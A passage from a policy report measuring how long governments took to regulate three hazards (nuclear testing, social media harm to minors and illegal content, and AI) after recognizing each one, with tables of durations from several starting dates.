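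In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules and signed them in June 1990. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990, 16.4 years after the treaty itself was signed. Both governments had said since 1976 that they would respect the limit anyway, so the long delay had less practical effect than it might seem. But the case shows that a single legislature can take far longer to approve a modest treaty than negotiators took to write it.

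### The 44-state rule

The end of the Cold War removed much of the reason to develop new warheads. The Soviet Union announced a pause in testing in 1991, and the United States carried out its last explosive test in September 1992. In 1993, the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, received a mandate to draft a comprehensive test ban, and it began work in January 1994.

The Conference on Disarmament can act only by consensus, and its talks ended in August 1996 without one, according to *30 years later* (2026) by International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. India was the main objector. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which needed only a majority and adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) on 10 September. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September, and President Clinton signed it that day.

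The treaty's text gives India a second veto, so getting around the first did not remove the difficulty. The CTBT enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its second annex, including India, have ratified it. These states had taken part in the Conference's work in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors. Russia, China and Britain wanted to be sure that the treaty would not bind them before it bound India, Pakistan and Israel. India had already said that it would not sign, and it objected to being pressured by a treaty it had rejected.

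The rule protects each state from giving up tests while a rival remains free, but it also lets any one of the 44 block the treaty for everyone. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed any 65 ratifications, and the CTBT has 179. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 188 states have signed it. Nine of the named states stand in the way:

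- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, while remaining a signatory.

The Council's own list also includes Indonesia, but that country ratified in 2012.

The US Senate voted on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, but support fell well short of the two-thirds majority needed to approve it. Opponents argued that the treaty would make it harder to modernize American weapons and that other countries would cheat undetected. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification, but the Senate did not vote on the treaty again during his presidency. When Russia withdrew its ratification, President Putin presented the step as matching the American position.

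Most governments have nevertheless behaved as though the ban were in force. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea is the only country to have tested this century, most recently in September 2017. The organization set up to run the treaty already operates a worldwide monitoring network. Daryl Kimball says in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that it works better than the treaty's negotiators envisioned. But inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force.

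### The moratorium in late 2026

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced an order to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the order went to the Department of War, which does not test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy tests them, and its tests need not involve a nuclear explosion. Some people took the order to mean explosive tests, while others thought Trump meant missile tests. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon denied any plan to resume nuclear explosions, and the Council on Foreign Relations found eleven months later that none had taken place.

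In late 2025, Russia also threatened to resume testing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warning that even considering a resumption was dangerous because one country's test could set off others. On 15 November 2026 the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that tests might resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would then respond, according to Moskva 24's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (2026).

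The United States justifies its position partly by alleging that China carried out a nuclear explosion in June 2020 with the force of 10 tons of TNT, less than a thousandth that of the Hiroshima bomb. China denies it. Data from the monitoring network and other seismic stations are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association. Explosions this small can escape detection, so IPPNW is too confident when it describes every signatory as compliant.

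The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes such a test as a violation of the CTBT. But China has signed the treaty without ratifying it, so even if the allegation is true, China has only the narrower duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

At a UN event on 8 October 2026, a US assistant secretary of state, Christopher Yeaw, argued that the treaty's verification system could not enforce a ban on explosions of every size. The US mission called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". This criticism is partly valid for very small tests, but the treaty would add short-notice inspections, which the United States is helping to block by not ratifying it. According to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026), China replied at the same session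 that nobody could challenge the consensus against testing. China has not ratified the treaty either.

American and Chinese officials have met quietly to discuss the allegation. In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France proposed talks among the five long-standing nuclear powers on better ways to detect tests of any size. On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps to limit arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

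### Durations from two starting points

The table gives durations in years. The comprehensive ban is a censored case, counted to December 2026.

| Step and date | From the first test (16 July 1945) | From Castle Bravo (1 March 1954) |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium begins, 31 October 1958; voluntary | 13.3 | 4.7 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty signed, 5 August 1963 | 18.1 | 9.4 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty enters into force, 10 October 1963 | 18.2 | 9.6 |
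| Threshold Test Ban Treaty signed, 3 July 1974 | 29.0 | 20.3 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty enters into force, 11 December 1990 | 45.4 | 36.8 |
| CTBT opens for signature, 24 September 1996 | 51.2 | 42.6 |
| CTBT enters into force | More than 81 | More than 72 |

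## Social media

The lag for social media depends on which event counts as recognition of the danger, because scientists still disagree about whether social media does much harm. They have no measure of its effect on teenagers comparable to the measurements of fallout in milk and children's teeth. Australia banned accounts for children under 16 about 18 years after the death of an American girl who had been bullied online, but 18 months after the US Surgeon General issued a formal warning.

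Social media poses two hazards. One is harm to minors, including bullying, sexual exploitation, compulsive use and possible damage to mental health. The other is the spread of illegal or manipulative content, such as incitement to violence or covert political influence, among users of any age. Governments regulated content first, partly because much of it was already illegal offline.

### Illegal and manipulative content

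Germany passed the first major law. In September 2015, as hatred of refugees spread on Facebook, justice minister Heiko Maas set up a task force with the platforms, which promised that December to review most reported posts within 24 hours. In tests published in March 2017, YouTube deleted 90% of the illegal posts that ordinary users reported, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. On 30 June 2017, the German parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG. Large platforms had to delete "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and usually had seven days for harder cases. Fines could reach €50 million. The Act took effect on 1 October 2017, and companies had until January 2018 to set up their complaints procedures.

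Germany could move quickly because NetzDG made platforms act on an existing criminal code rather than creating new speech offences. Critics objected that the law encouraged platforms to delete too much, because they could be fined for leaving up illegal posts but not for deleting lawful ones.

It is harder to say when governments recognized the danger of manipulation. On 17 March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The scandal showed that data had been misused, but not that the firm's profiling had changed many votes. The EU had adopted its general data-protection law in April 2016, almost two years before the scandal, and the law began to apply ten weeks after the news broke.

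The EU's Digital Services Act covers both hazards. *Social media, adolescent mental health, and diet*, a policy analysis, lists illegal content, disinformation and the protection of children among its targets. The European Commission proposed the Act in December 2020, and Parliament and Council adopted it on 19 October 2022. It entered into force that November and applied to the largest platforms from August 2023 and fully from 17 February 2024. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those to elections and minors, and no platform may use profiling to target advertisements at minors. The Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million on X, in December 2025, more than three years after adoption. The fine concerned advertising records, researchers' access to data and misleading verification badges.

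The British government published its plans to regulate online platforms in April 2019, a few months after the father of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had killed herself in 2017, said publicly that Instagram had helped to kill her. The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, but its main duties took effect only after the regulator, Ofcom, had issued codes of practice. Platforms had to comply with the duties on illegal content from 17 March 2025 and with those protecting children from 25 July 2025, more than six years after the plans appeared.

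### When did the danger to children become known?

Megan Meier, a 13-year-old in Missouri, killed herself in October 2006 after a neighbour's family used a fake MySpace profile to befriend and then torment her. In 2008 Missouri extended its harassment law to electronic messages, but the law bound only the people who sent them, not the platforms that carried them. Australia went further in its Enhancing Online Safety for Children Act of 2015, which created a commissioner who could have cyberbullying material taken down. If cyberbullying is the hazard, a national rule came less than nine years after Meier's death.

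Worries about mental health came later. In March 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics described "Facebook depression" in teenagers who spent a lot of time on social media. This may be the best candidate for a first warning, but it had little evidence behind it. The subject reached a wide audience in August 2017, when the psychologist Jean Twenge argued in *The Atlantic* that depression and loneliness among American teenagers had risen sharply since about 2012, as smartphones became common, and that phones and social media were largely responsible.

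In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had copied. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such problems. The slide was based on what girls believed, so it was weak evidence that Instagram caused the harm, but much better evidence that the company knew of a possible harm and had not told the public.

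The US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory on 23 May 2023. *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as finding too little evidence to determine whether social media was sufficiently safe for children. Saying that safety is unproven is a weaker claim than saying that social media is harmful. Seven months later a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population.

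### The evidence on teenage mental health

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski's *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Researchers can define "well-being" and "technology use" in thousands of defensible ways and may pick whichever gives a striking result, so Orben and Przybylski ran the analysis across the whole range of definitions. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06, and eating potatoes had almost as strong a negative association with well-being.

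Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied in 2020 that this average hid the problem because it combined social media with television and other screen use, and girls with boys. Haidt, a social psychologist whose book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) popularized the idea of an age limit of 16, puts the correlation between social media use and poor mental health among girls at roughly 0.15 to 0.20. A correlation of 0.20 explains about 4% of the variation, ten times Orben and Przybylski's figure. Both calculations may be right, since they measure different things, but neither shows whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or whether those who are already unhappy use it more.

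*Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, provides stronger causal evidence. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, so the paper compares students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that did not yet. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Because whole campuses gained access at once, the design also captures effects on students who did not use Facebook, which an experiment on individuals would miss. But the students were adults, and Facebook in 2005 had no endless feed of recommended videos.

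Experiments usually ask some participants to give up or cut down on social media. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 of them in 2024 and found an average benefit of about 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that studies lasting weeks tended to show an improvement, but Ferguson had mixed them with studies lasting a day or so, when people may simply miss their phones. Most participants in these experiments, too, were adults or university students.

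Newer work has not settled the matter. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that reviews of earlier reviews find only small associations between social media and mental health. A small average could still hide serious harm to a minority, and Barnes and colleagues point out that the associations depend on the teenager and what they see. On present evidence, social media probably has a modest harmful effect on some adolescents, but it has not been shown to have caused most of the rise in teenage depression.

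### What the dispute does to the lag

If Twenge's 2017 account is correct, Australia took more than seven years to pass its law. But anyone who thinks the science is still unsettled can argue that the Australian parliament acted before the hazard was established, so there was no lag. Better dates cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about whether social media harmed teenagers.

Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper on CFCs also made a prediction that was disputed until later measurements confirmed it. If research eventually proves Haidt right, the paediatricians' 2011 report may come to look like a neglected warning. Otherwise, it may be seen as needless alarm, like the campaigns against comic books and violent video games.

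The date of official acknowledgement depends less on hindsight, but governments can influence when it falls. A government that resists the evidence for ten years, then legislates within months of accepting it, will appear to have acted quickly. Using a range of starting dates is therefore more honest than giving a single figure.

Legislators have acted while the dispute continues. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, which reports a survey of teenagers in Bradford, England, predicts that policymakers will act before there is conclusive evidence, because causal effects are hard to study and the public wants regulation. A 2024 UK survey found that 72% of adults favoured a ban for under-16s.

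### Age limits in Australia and elsewhere

The Australian government introduced its minimum-age bill on 21 November 2024, and Parliament passed it eight days later. Platforms had until 10 December 2025 to start taking "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts. A company that fails to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. The rule covers accounts, so children may still watch videos that don't require a login.

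Other countries followed within months:

- Brazil began applying a law in March 2026 that makes platforms verify ages and link the accounts of under-16s to their parents', according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*. Its president had signed the law the previous September.
- Indonesia started deactivating under-16s' accounts on "high risk platforms", including TikTok and Roblox, from 28 March, according to The Standard's *From Australia to Europe countries move to curb children's social media access*.
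- The United Arab Emirates restricted social media for under-15s in June, as Tusing (2026), in *UAE bans social media for under-15s*, reported.

Counts of these countries depend on the definition used. In April, OECD's *The push for social media age restrictions is spreading fast* (2026) counted 25 countries with some activity, only three of which had laws in force. In July, AFP counted five with restrictions in force, and in September, Ayobami (2026), in *Countries move to ban social media for children*, counted seven by including measures not yet implemented. Britain announced a ban for under-16s on 15 June, but this was a proposal and not yet law, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *UK lessons from Australia and France*. France's National Assembly has passed a bill with an age limit of 15. Perrino (2026), in *The World’s Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, finds that governments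 more often require platforms to design safer services than ban children outright.

### Do Australian children still have accounts?

Most Australian under-16s who had social media accounts appear to have kept them despite the ban. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Australia has roughly two million children aged 10 to 15, but the removals don't establish near-total compliance because one child may hold accounts on several platforms and can open new ones.

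Surveys of children are more informative. The regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and again about three months into it. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, and the share using such a platform fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. The most common reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform had not yet asked their age. Most of the children surveyed reported little or no change in their well-being, but so few had stopped using social media that this result does not test the theory behind the law.

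Barnes and colleagues surveyed 408 adolescents before and after the ban and found over 85% of the under-16s still on restricted platforms. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. To estimate the law's effect, they compared teenagers just below 16 with those just above, since the two groups should differ little except in whether the ban applies to them. They found no clear jump in use at age 16. However, they had planned their sample to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. BMJ Group adds that the participants were concentrated in the state of New South Wales.

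A later survey had similar results. Of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, 57 had lost an account but 105 had kept or created at least one, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Daily use reported in July 2026 was similar to that reported by a different group in February 2024.

The platforms' weak age checks explain much of this. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), the regulator's first compliance report, describes platforms that let children repeat an age check until they passed as 16. Amrit Kaur Purba, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*, distinguished between legislating a restriction and enforcing it.

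Enforcement has been slow. In October 2026 the communications minister, Anika Wells, said the regulator was preparing a case against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, but it had not yet filed one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replies that it has removed over 750,000 accounts and that phone makers or app stores should check ages instead. In June the government had proposed doubling the maximum fine (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). In November the High Court heard challenges to the law from the forum Reddit and a rights group, which argue that the ban infringes the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution (ABC News, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*).

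### Why Congress passed only narrow laws

American law gave platforms strong protection before social media existed. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service is not the publisher of what its users post, and courts have read the law to block most lawsuits over users' content. Congress could repeal Section 230, but the First Amendment's protection of speech would remain. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that California could not ban the sale of violent video games to minors, who also have speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a platform's selection and ranking of posts as protected expression. Lower courts have blocked several state laws requiring age checks or parental consent for social media, although in 2025 the Supreme Court let Texas require age checks on pornography sites.

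The Kids Online Safety Act, introduced in February 2022, tried to avoid these problems by regulating platform design. It would have given platforms a duty of care towards minors. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on that bill. Civil liberties groups feared that platforms would delete lawful material on subjects like sexuality to avoid being sued, and House Republican leaders also raised free-speech objections. The bill's sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

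The federal laws that did pass were narrow. A 1998 privacy law restricts the collection of data from children under 13, which is why many platforms set 13 as their minimum age. In 2018 Congress removed Section 230's protection for some claims about sex trafficking. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, gave platforms a year to set up a system to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a request.

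Courts have put more pressure on the companies than Congress has. Plaintiffs now sue over features such as endless scrolling and notifications, arguing that Section 230 does not protect a company's own design choices. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. A day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their services compulsively as a child, and awarded her $6 million. Both companies said they would appeal. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle US states' claims that it had designed its platforms to keep young users hooked (Reuters, *Factbox-From Australia to Europe, countries move to curb children's social media access*, 2026). Lawyers have since brought a class action against Meta in Australia (de Guzman, *Meta Sued in Australia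 Over Alleged Harm to Children*, 2026).

A verdict binds only the parties to the case, so this report does not count it as a binding rule. Still, the threat of thousands more lawsuits may change how platforms treat children before a statute does.

### Durations for the two hazards

The first table covers harm to minors and gives durations in years from four possible starting dates. The American row is censored at December 2026.

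| Rule and date | From Megan Meier's death (17 October 2006) | From Twenge's article (3 August 2017) | From the leaked research (14 September 2021) | From the Surgeon General's advisory (23 May 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian cyberbullying scheme begins, 1 July 2015 | 8.7 | Rule came first | Rule came first | Rule came first |
| EU Digital Services Act adopted, 19 October 2022 | 16.0 | 5.2 | 1.1 | Rule came first |
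| UK Online Safety Act becomes law, 26 October 2023 | 17.0 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Australian minimum-age law passed, 29 November 2024 | 18.1 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| UK duties to protect children apply, 25 July 2025 | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Australian minimum-age law applies, 10 December 2025 | 19.1 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| US federal duty of care towards minors | More than 20 | More than 9 | More than 5 | More than 3 |

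The shortest durations are misleading because the European and British bills were under way before the Surgeon General's advisory and were not a response to it.

For illegal and manipulative content, official acknowledgement dates from the German task force. Durations from it are approximate because they run from mid-September 2015.

| Rule and date | From official acknowledgement in Germany (September 2015) | From the Cambridge Analytica reports (17 March 2018) |
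|---|---|---|
| NetzDG passed, 30 June 2017 | 1.8 | Rule came first |
| NetzDG complaints procedures required, 1 January 2018 | 2.3 | Rule came first |
| EU Digital Services Act adopted, 19 October 2022 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| UK Online Safety Act becomes law, 26 October 2023 | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| EU Digital Services Act applies fully, 17 February 2024 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| UK duties on illegal content apply, 17 March 2025 | 9.5 | 7.0 |

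## The EU AI Act and other binding rules on AI

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, three years and three months after the European Commission proposed it, but its last duties do not apply until August 2028. China had binding rules on chatbots by August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The US Congress has not yet passed a general law on AI. As with social media, these timelines differ partly because the rules address separate hazards. Governments have dealt with biased hiring software, politically unwelcome chatbot answers and help with building biological weapons at different speeds.

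### Two possible starts in Europe

The European Parliament formally treated AI as a hazard on 16 February 2017, in its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. The resolution names risks to safety, privacy, dignity and equal treatment, and asks for humans to keep control of intelligent machines at all times. It also acknowledges that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. The resolution created no duties and could only ask the Commission to propose a law. Many of its requests concerned the narrower question of who should pay when a robot causes damage.

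The European Commission set out its own plan for regulation three years later, on 19 February 2020. Its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* lists opaque decisions, discrimination, intrusion into private life and criminal use as risks, and proposes rules aimed mainly at high-risk applications. It does not cover military AI.

The White Paper is the better starting point for measuring political delay, because it came from the institution that could start the legislative process. But an EU institution had already named most of the same risks by 2017, so that year's resolution is the better starting point for measuring the lag from official acknowledgement.

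### How ChatGPT changed the bill

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 (European Commission, *Europe fit for the Digital Age*, 2021). The proposal sorted AI systems by their use. It would ban a few uses, place strict duties on high-risk ones such as screening job applicants, and, for some others, require that people be told they were dealing with AI. It would add no duties for the rest.

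This approach did not suit a model that can write software, answer medical questions and draft letters, because such a model has no single use. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 months into the legislative process. The Council was already working on rules for general-purpose systems, and the position it settled a week later left the details for the Commission to write afterwards. Parliament went further in June 2023 and added duties for the developers of the underlying models. That November France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect young European AI companies. Negotiators agreed on binding duties in December 2023.

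Under the final text, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for and reduce large-scale dangers, including cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological or chemical weapons. They must protect these models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has systemic risk.

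Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and the Council in May. The EU published it on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August.

The lag from ChatGPT's release was therefore 2 years and 8 months to the first duties on general-purpose models, in August 2025, and 3 years and 8 months to the first possible fines for breaking them. These figures overstate how quickly the EU can respond to a new hazard, because legislators could add a chapter to a bill they were already negotiating. If ChatGPT had appeared two years later, they would have had to amend a finished law or begin a new one.

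### When each duty applies

The table shows the main steps as they now stand, with durations in years. Each figure in the first column of durations would be three years lower if counted from the White Paper instead of the resolution.

| Date and step | From Parliament's resolution (16 February 2017) | From the proposal (21 April 2021) | From ChatGPT (30 November 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024: Act enters into force | 7.5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
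| 2 February 2025: first eight bans apply | 8.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 2 August 2025: duties for general-purpose models apply | 8.5 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 August 2026: Commission can fine providers of those models | 9.5 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 2 December 2027: duties for high-risk uses apply | 10.8 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 2 August 2028: duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | 11.5 | 7.3 | 5.7 |

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the banned practices, including social scoring, indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring emotions at work or in schools. For the first six months of these bans, nobody could be fined under the Act for breaking them, because its chapter on penalties did not apply until August 2025.

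High-risk uses include software that sorts CVs, marks exams or decides who can borrow money, as well as some systems for policing and border control. The regulated products include medical devices, toys and lifts. The Commission had these hazards in mind in 2020, and the rules on them will apply last. The chapter on general-purpose models, which legislators added late, has applied since 2025.

Even the later dates do not apply to all AI already on the market. Providers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. High-risk systems sold before the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, more than nine years after the Act was proposed.

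### The missing standards

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but it doesn't give engineers a way to test for these qualities. Technical standards are supposed to provide those tests. A company that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Without such a standard, the company has to demonstrate compliance itself.

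In May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, the Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, shows that the bodies missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then missed the August 2025 deadline that the Commission set in June. The first standard, on how a provider should manage quality, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

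No such standards exist for general-purpose models, because the Commission had not asked for any by October 2026. It instead directs companies to a voluntary code of practice. Signing the code helps a company demonstrate compliance but does not create the same legal presumption.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of a package of changes to digital laws. The part on AI became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delayed the duties for high-risk uses by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products by 12 months, to August 2028.

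The original duties would have begun in August 2026 if legislators had failed to agree. Parliament and Council negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council followed on 29 June. Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but the Official Journal records the June dates. It published the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

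The EU took 39 months to bring the AI Act into force and eight months to postpone part of it. The two periods are not fully comparable, because changing dates is simpler than writing a new system of regulation. But the postponement shows that an application date in a published law is a forecast, since legislators can still change it.

### Was the delay justified?

The official case for the changes is that both the standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. The European Union argues in the regulation's preamble that, without them, companies would have faced much higher costs than legislators had intended. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the changes give companies legal certainty and make Europe more competitive.

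*European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) reports early reactions to the proposal. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay and wanted further changes. Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents companies that test and certify products, pointed out that many member states had missed their August 2025 deadline to name authorities. Until they did, nobody could approve the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems.

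Taidi's point is strong for medical devices and for identifying people by their faces, but much weaker for CV-sorting and credit-scoring software. The Act lets the makers of most such software assess themselves, so a shortage of independent assessors does not explain why their duties had to be delayed.

Laura Caroli, who worked on Parliament's side of the original negotiations, challenged the other half of the official case, which concerned standards. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli (2025) notes that the standards are voluntary and that a company can prove compliance in other ways. But the law requires enforcement authorities, so Caroli considers the member states' delay in setting them up the more substantial problem. Some of the governments that approved the postponement in the Council had therefore helped to make it necessary by being late themselves.

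Caroli also saw a perverse incentive in the Commission's proposal. The duties could have begun early if the standards were ready, so companies had a reason to slow down the writing of standards. Parliament and the Council removed that incentive by setting fixed dates. Companies may still hope that another delay in the standards will lead to another postponement of the duties.

Consumer groups objected that people could be harmed in the meantime. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a campaign group, warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without the person knowing AI was involved. European laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to that lender. But they mostly help after the harm has occurred, whereas the AI Act would have required the software's maker to look for bias before selling it.

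The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes a different criticism in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the extra time fixes none of its faults. One set of standards has to serve hospitals, police forces and schools, and few assessment bodies are qualified to check a product against several EU laws at once. A company that could not comply in 2026 for lack of a standard may be in the same position when the postponement ends. (Raposo puts it at 17 months, one too many.)

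The slow arrival of the standards supports this worry. The delay also does lasting harm, because it gives companies more time to put systems on the market that escape the new duties. A firm could release a recruitment program in November 2027 and keep selling it without complying for as long as the design stays essentially the same. Most software changes often, which limits the damage, but the rule gives companies a reason to avoid significant improvements.

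There was a reasonable case for some delay, at least for products that need outside assessment, but a weaker one for delaying every high-risk use by the same 16 months.

### A ban that took less than a year

The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, generated large numbers of sexualized images of real women and children from ordinary photographs. The Commission's proposal, then a few weeks old, did not address the problem, and legislators added the ban.

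The ban covers apps built to make such images, as well as general systems that can foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. It also forbids people from using any AI system to make them. It has applied since 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the Grok scandal.

In June 2019, more than seven years before the ban applied, an app called DeepNude offered to digitally undress women in photographs. A bill was already before the legislature when the scandal broke, as one had been when ChatGPT was released, and hardly any politician wanted to defend the practice.

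### China's measures on generative AI

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023. It and six other agencies issued the final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services that July. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release.

The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must prevent content that endangers the state or contradicts "core socialist values". They must also prevent discrimination and privacy violations, use only lawfully obtained training data, and keep children from becoming dependent on the services. If a service can influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and register the algorithm with the regulator.

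The agencies softened the draft before issuing it. The April version required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee, while the final version requires effective steps to make it more accurate. The final version also exempts research and products that are not offered to the public, so a company could develop a dangerous model for its own use without falling under the measures.

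The agencies could act quickly because existing laws on cybersecurity and personal data gave them the power to make such rules, and because they had recent practice. China had regulated recommendation algorithms from March 2022 and had issued rules on deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) five days before ChatGPT appeared. The Commission calls the AI Act the first comprehensive legal framework on AI, but China's narrower rules came earlier.

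### Pledges first, then law in the United States

The American government began with promises from companies. On 21 July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, told the White House that they would test their models for dangers before release, share information about risks and develop ways to label AI-generated content. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries pledged to publish safety frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The frameworks were due by February 2025, and several of the companies missed the deadline.

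The White House pledges came less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, even sooner than the Chinese measures, but they were not binding. The EU's similar AI Pact, which invites companies to follow parts of the AI Act before they have to, is not binding either.

On 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, President Biden went beyond pledges and issued an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. An executive order can be issued quickly because no legislature has to approve it, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly for the same reason.

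California turned some of the pledges into law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked experts for advice, which they gave in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Newsom signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026, 3.1 years after ChatGPT's release.

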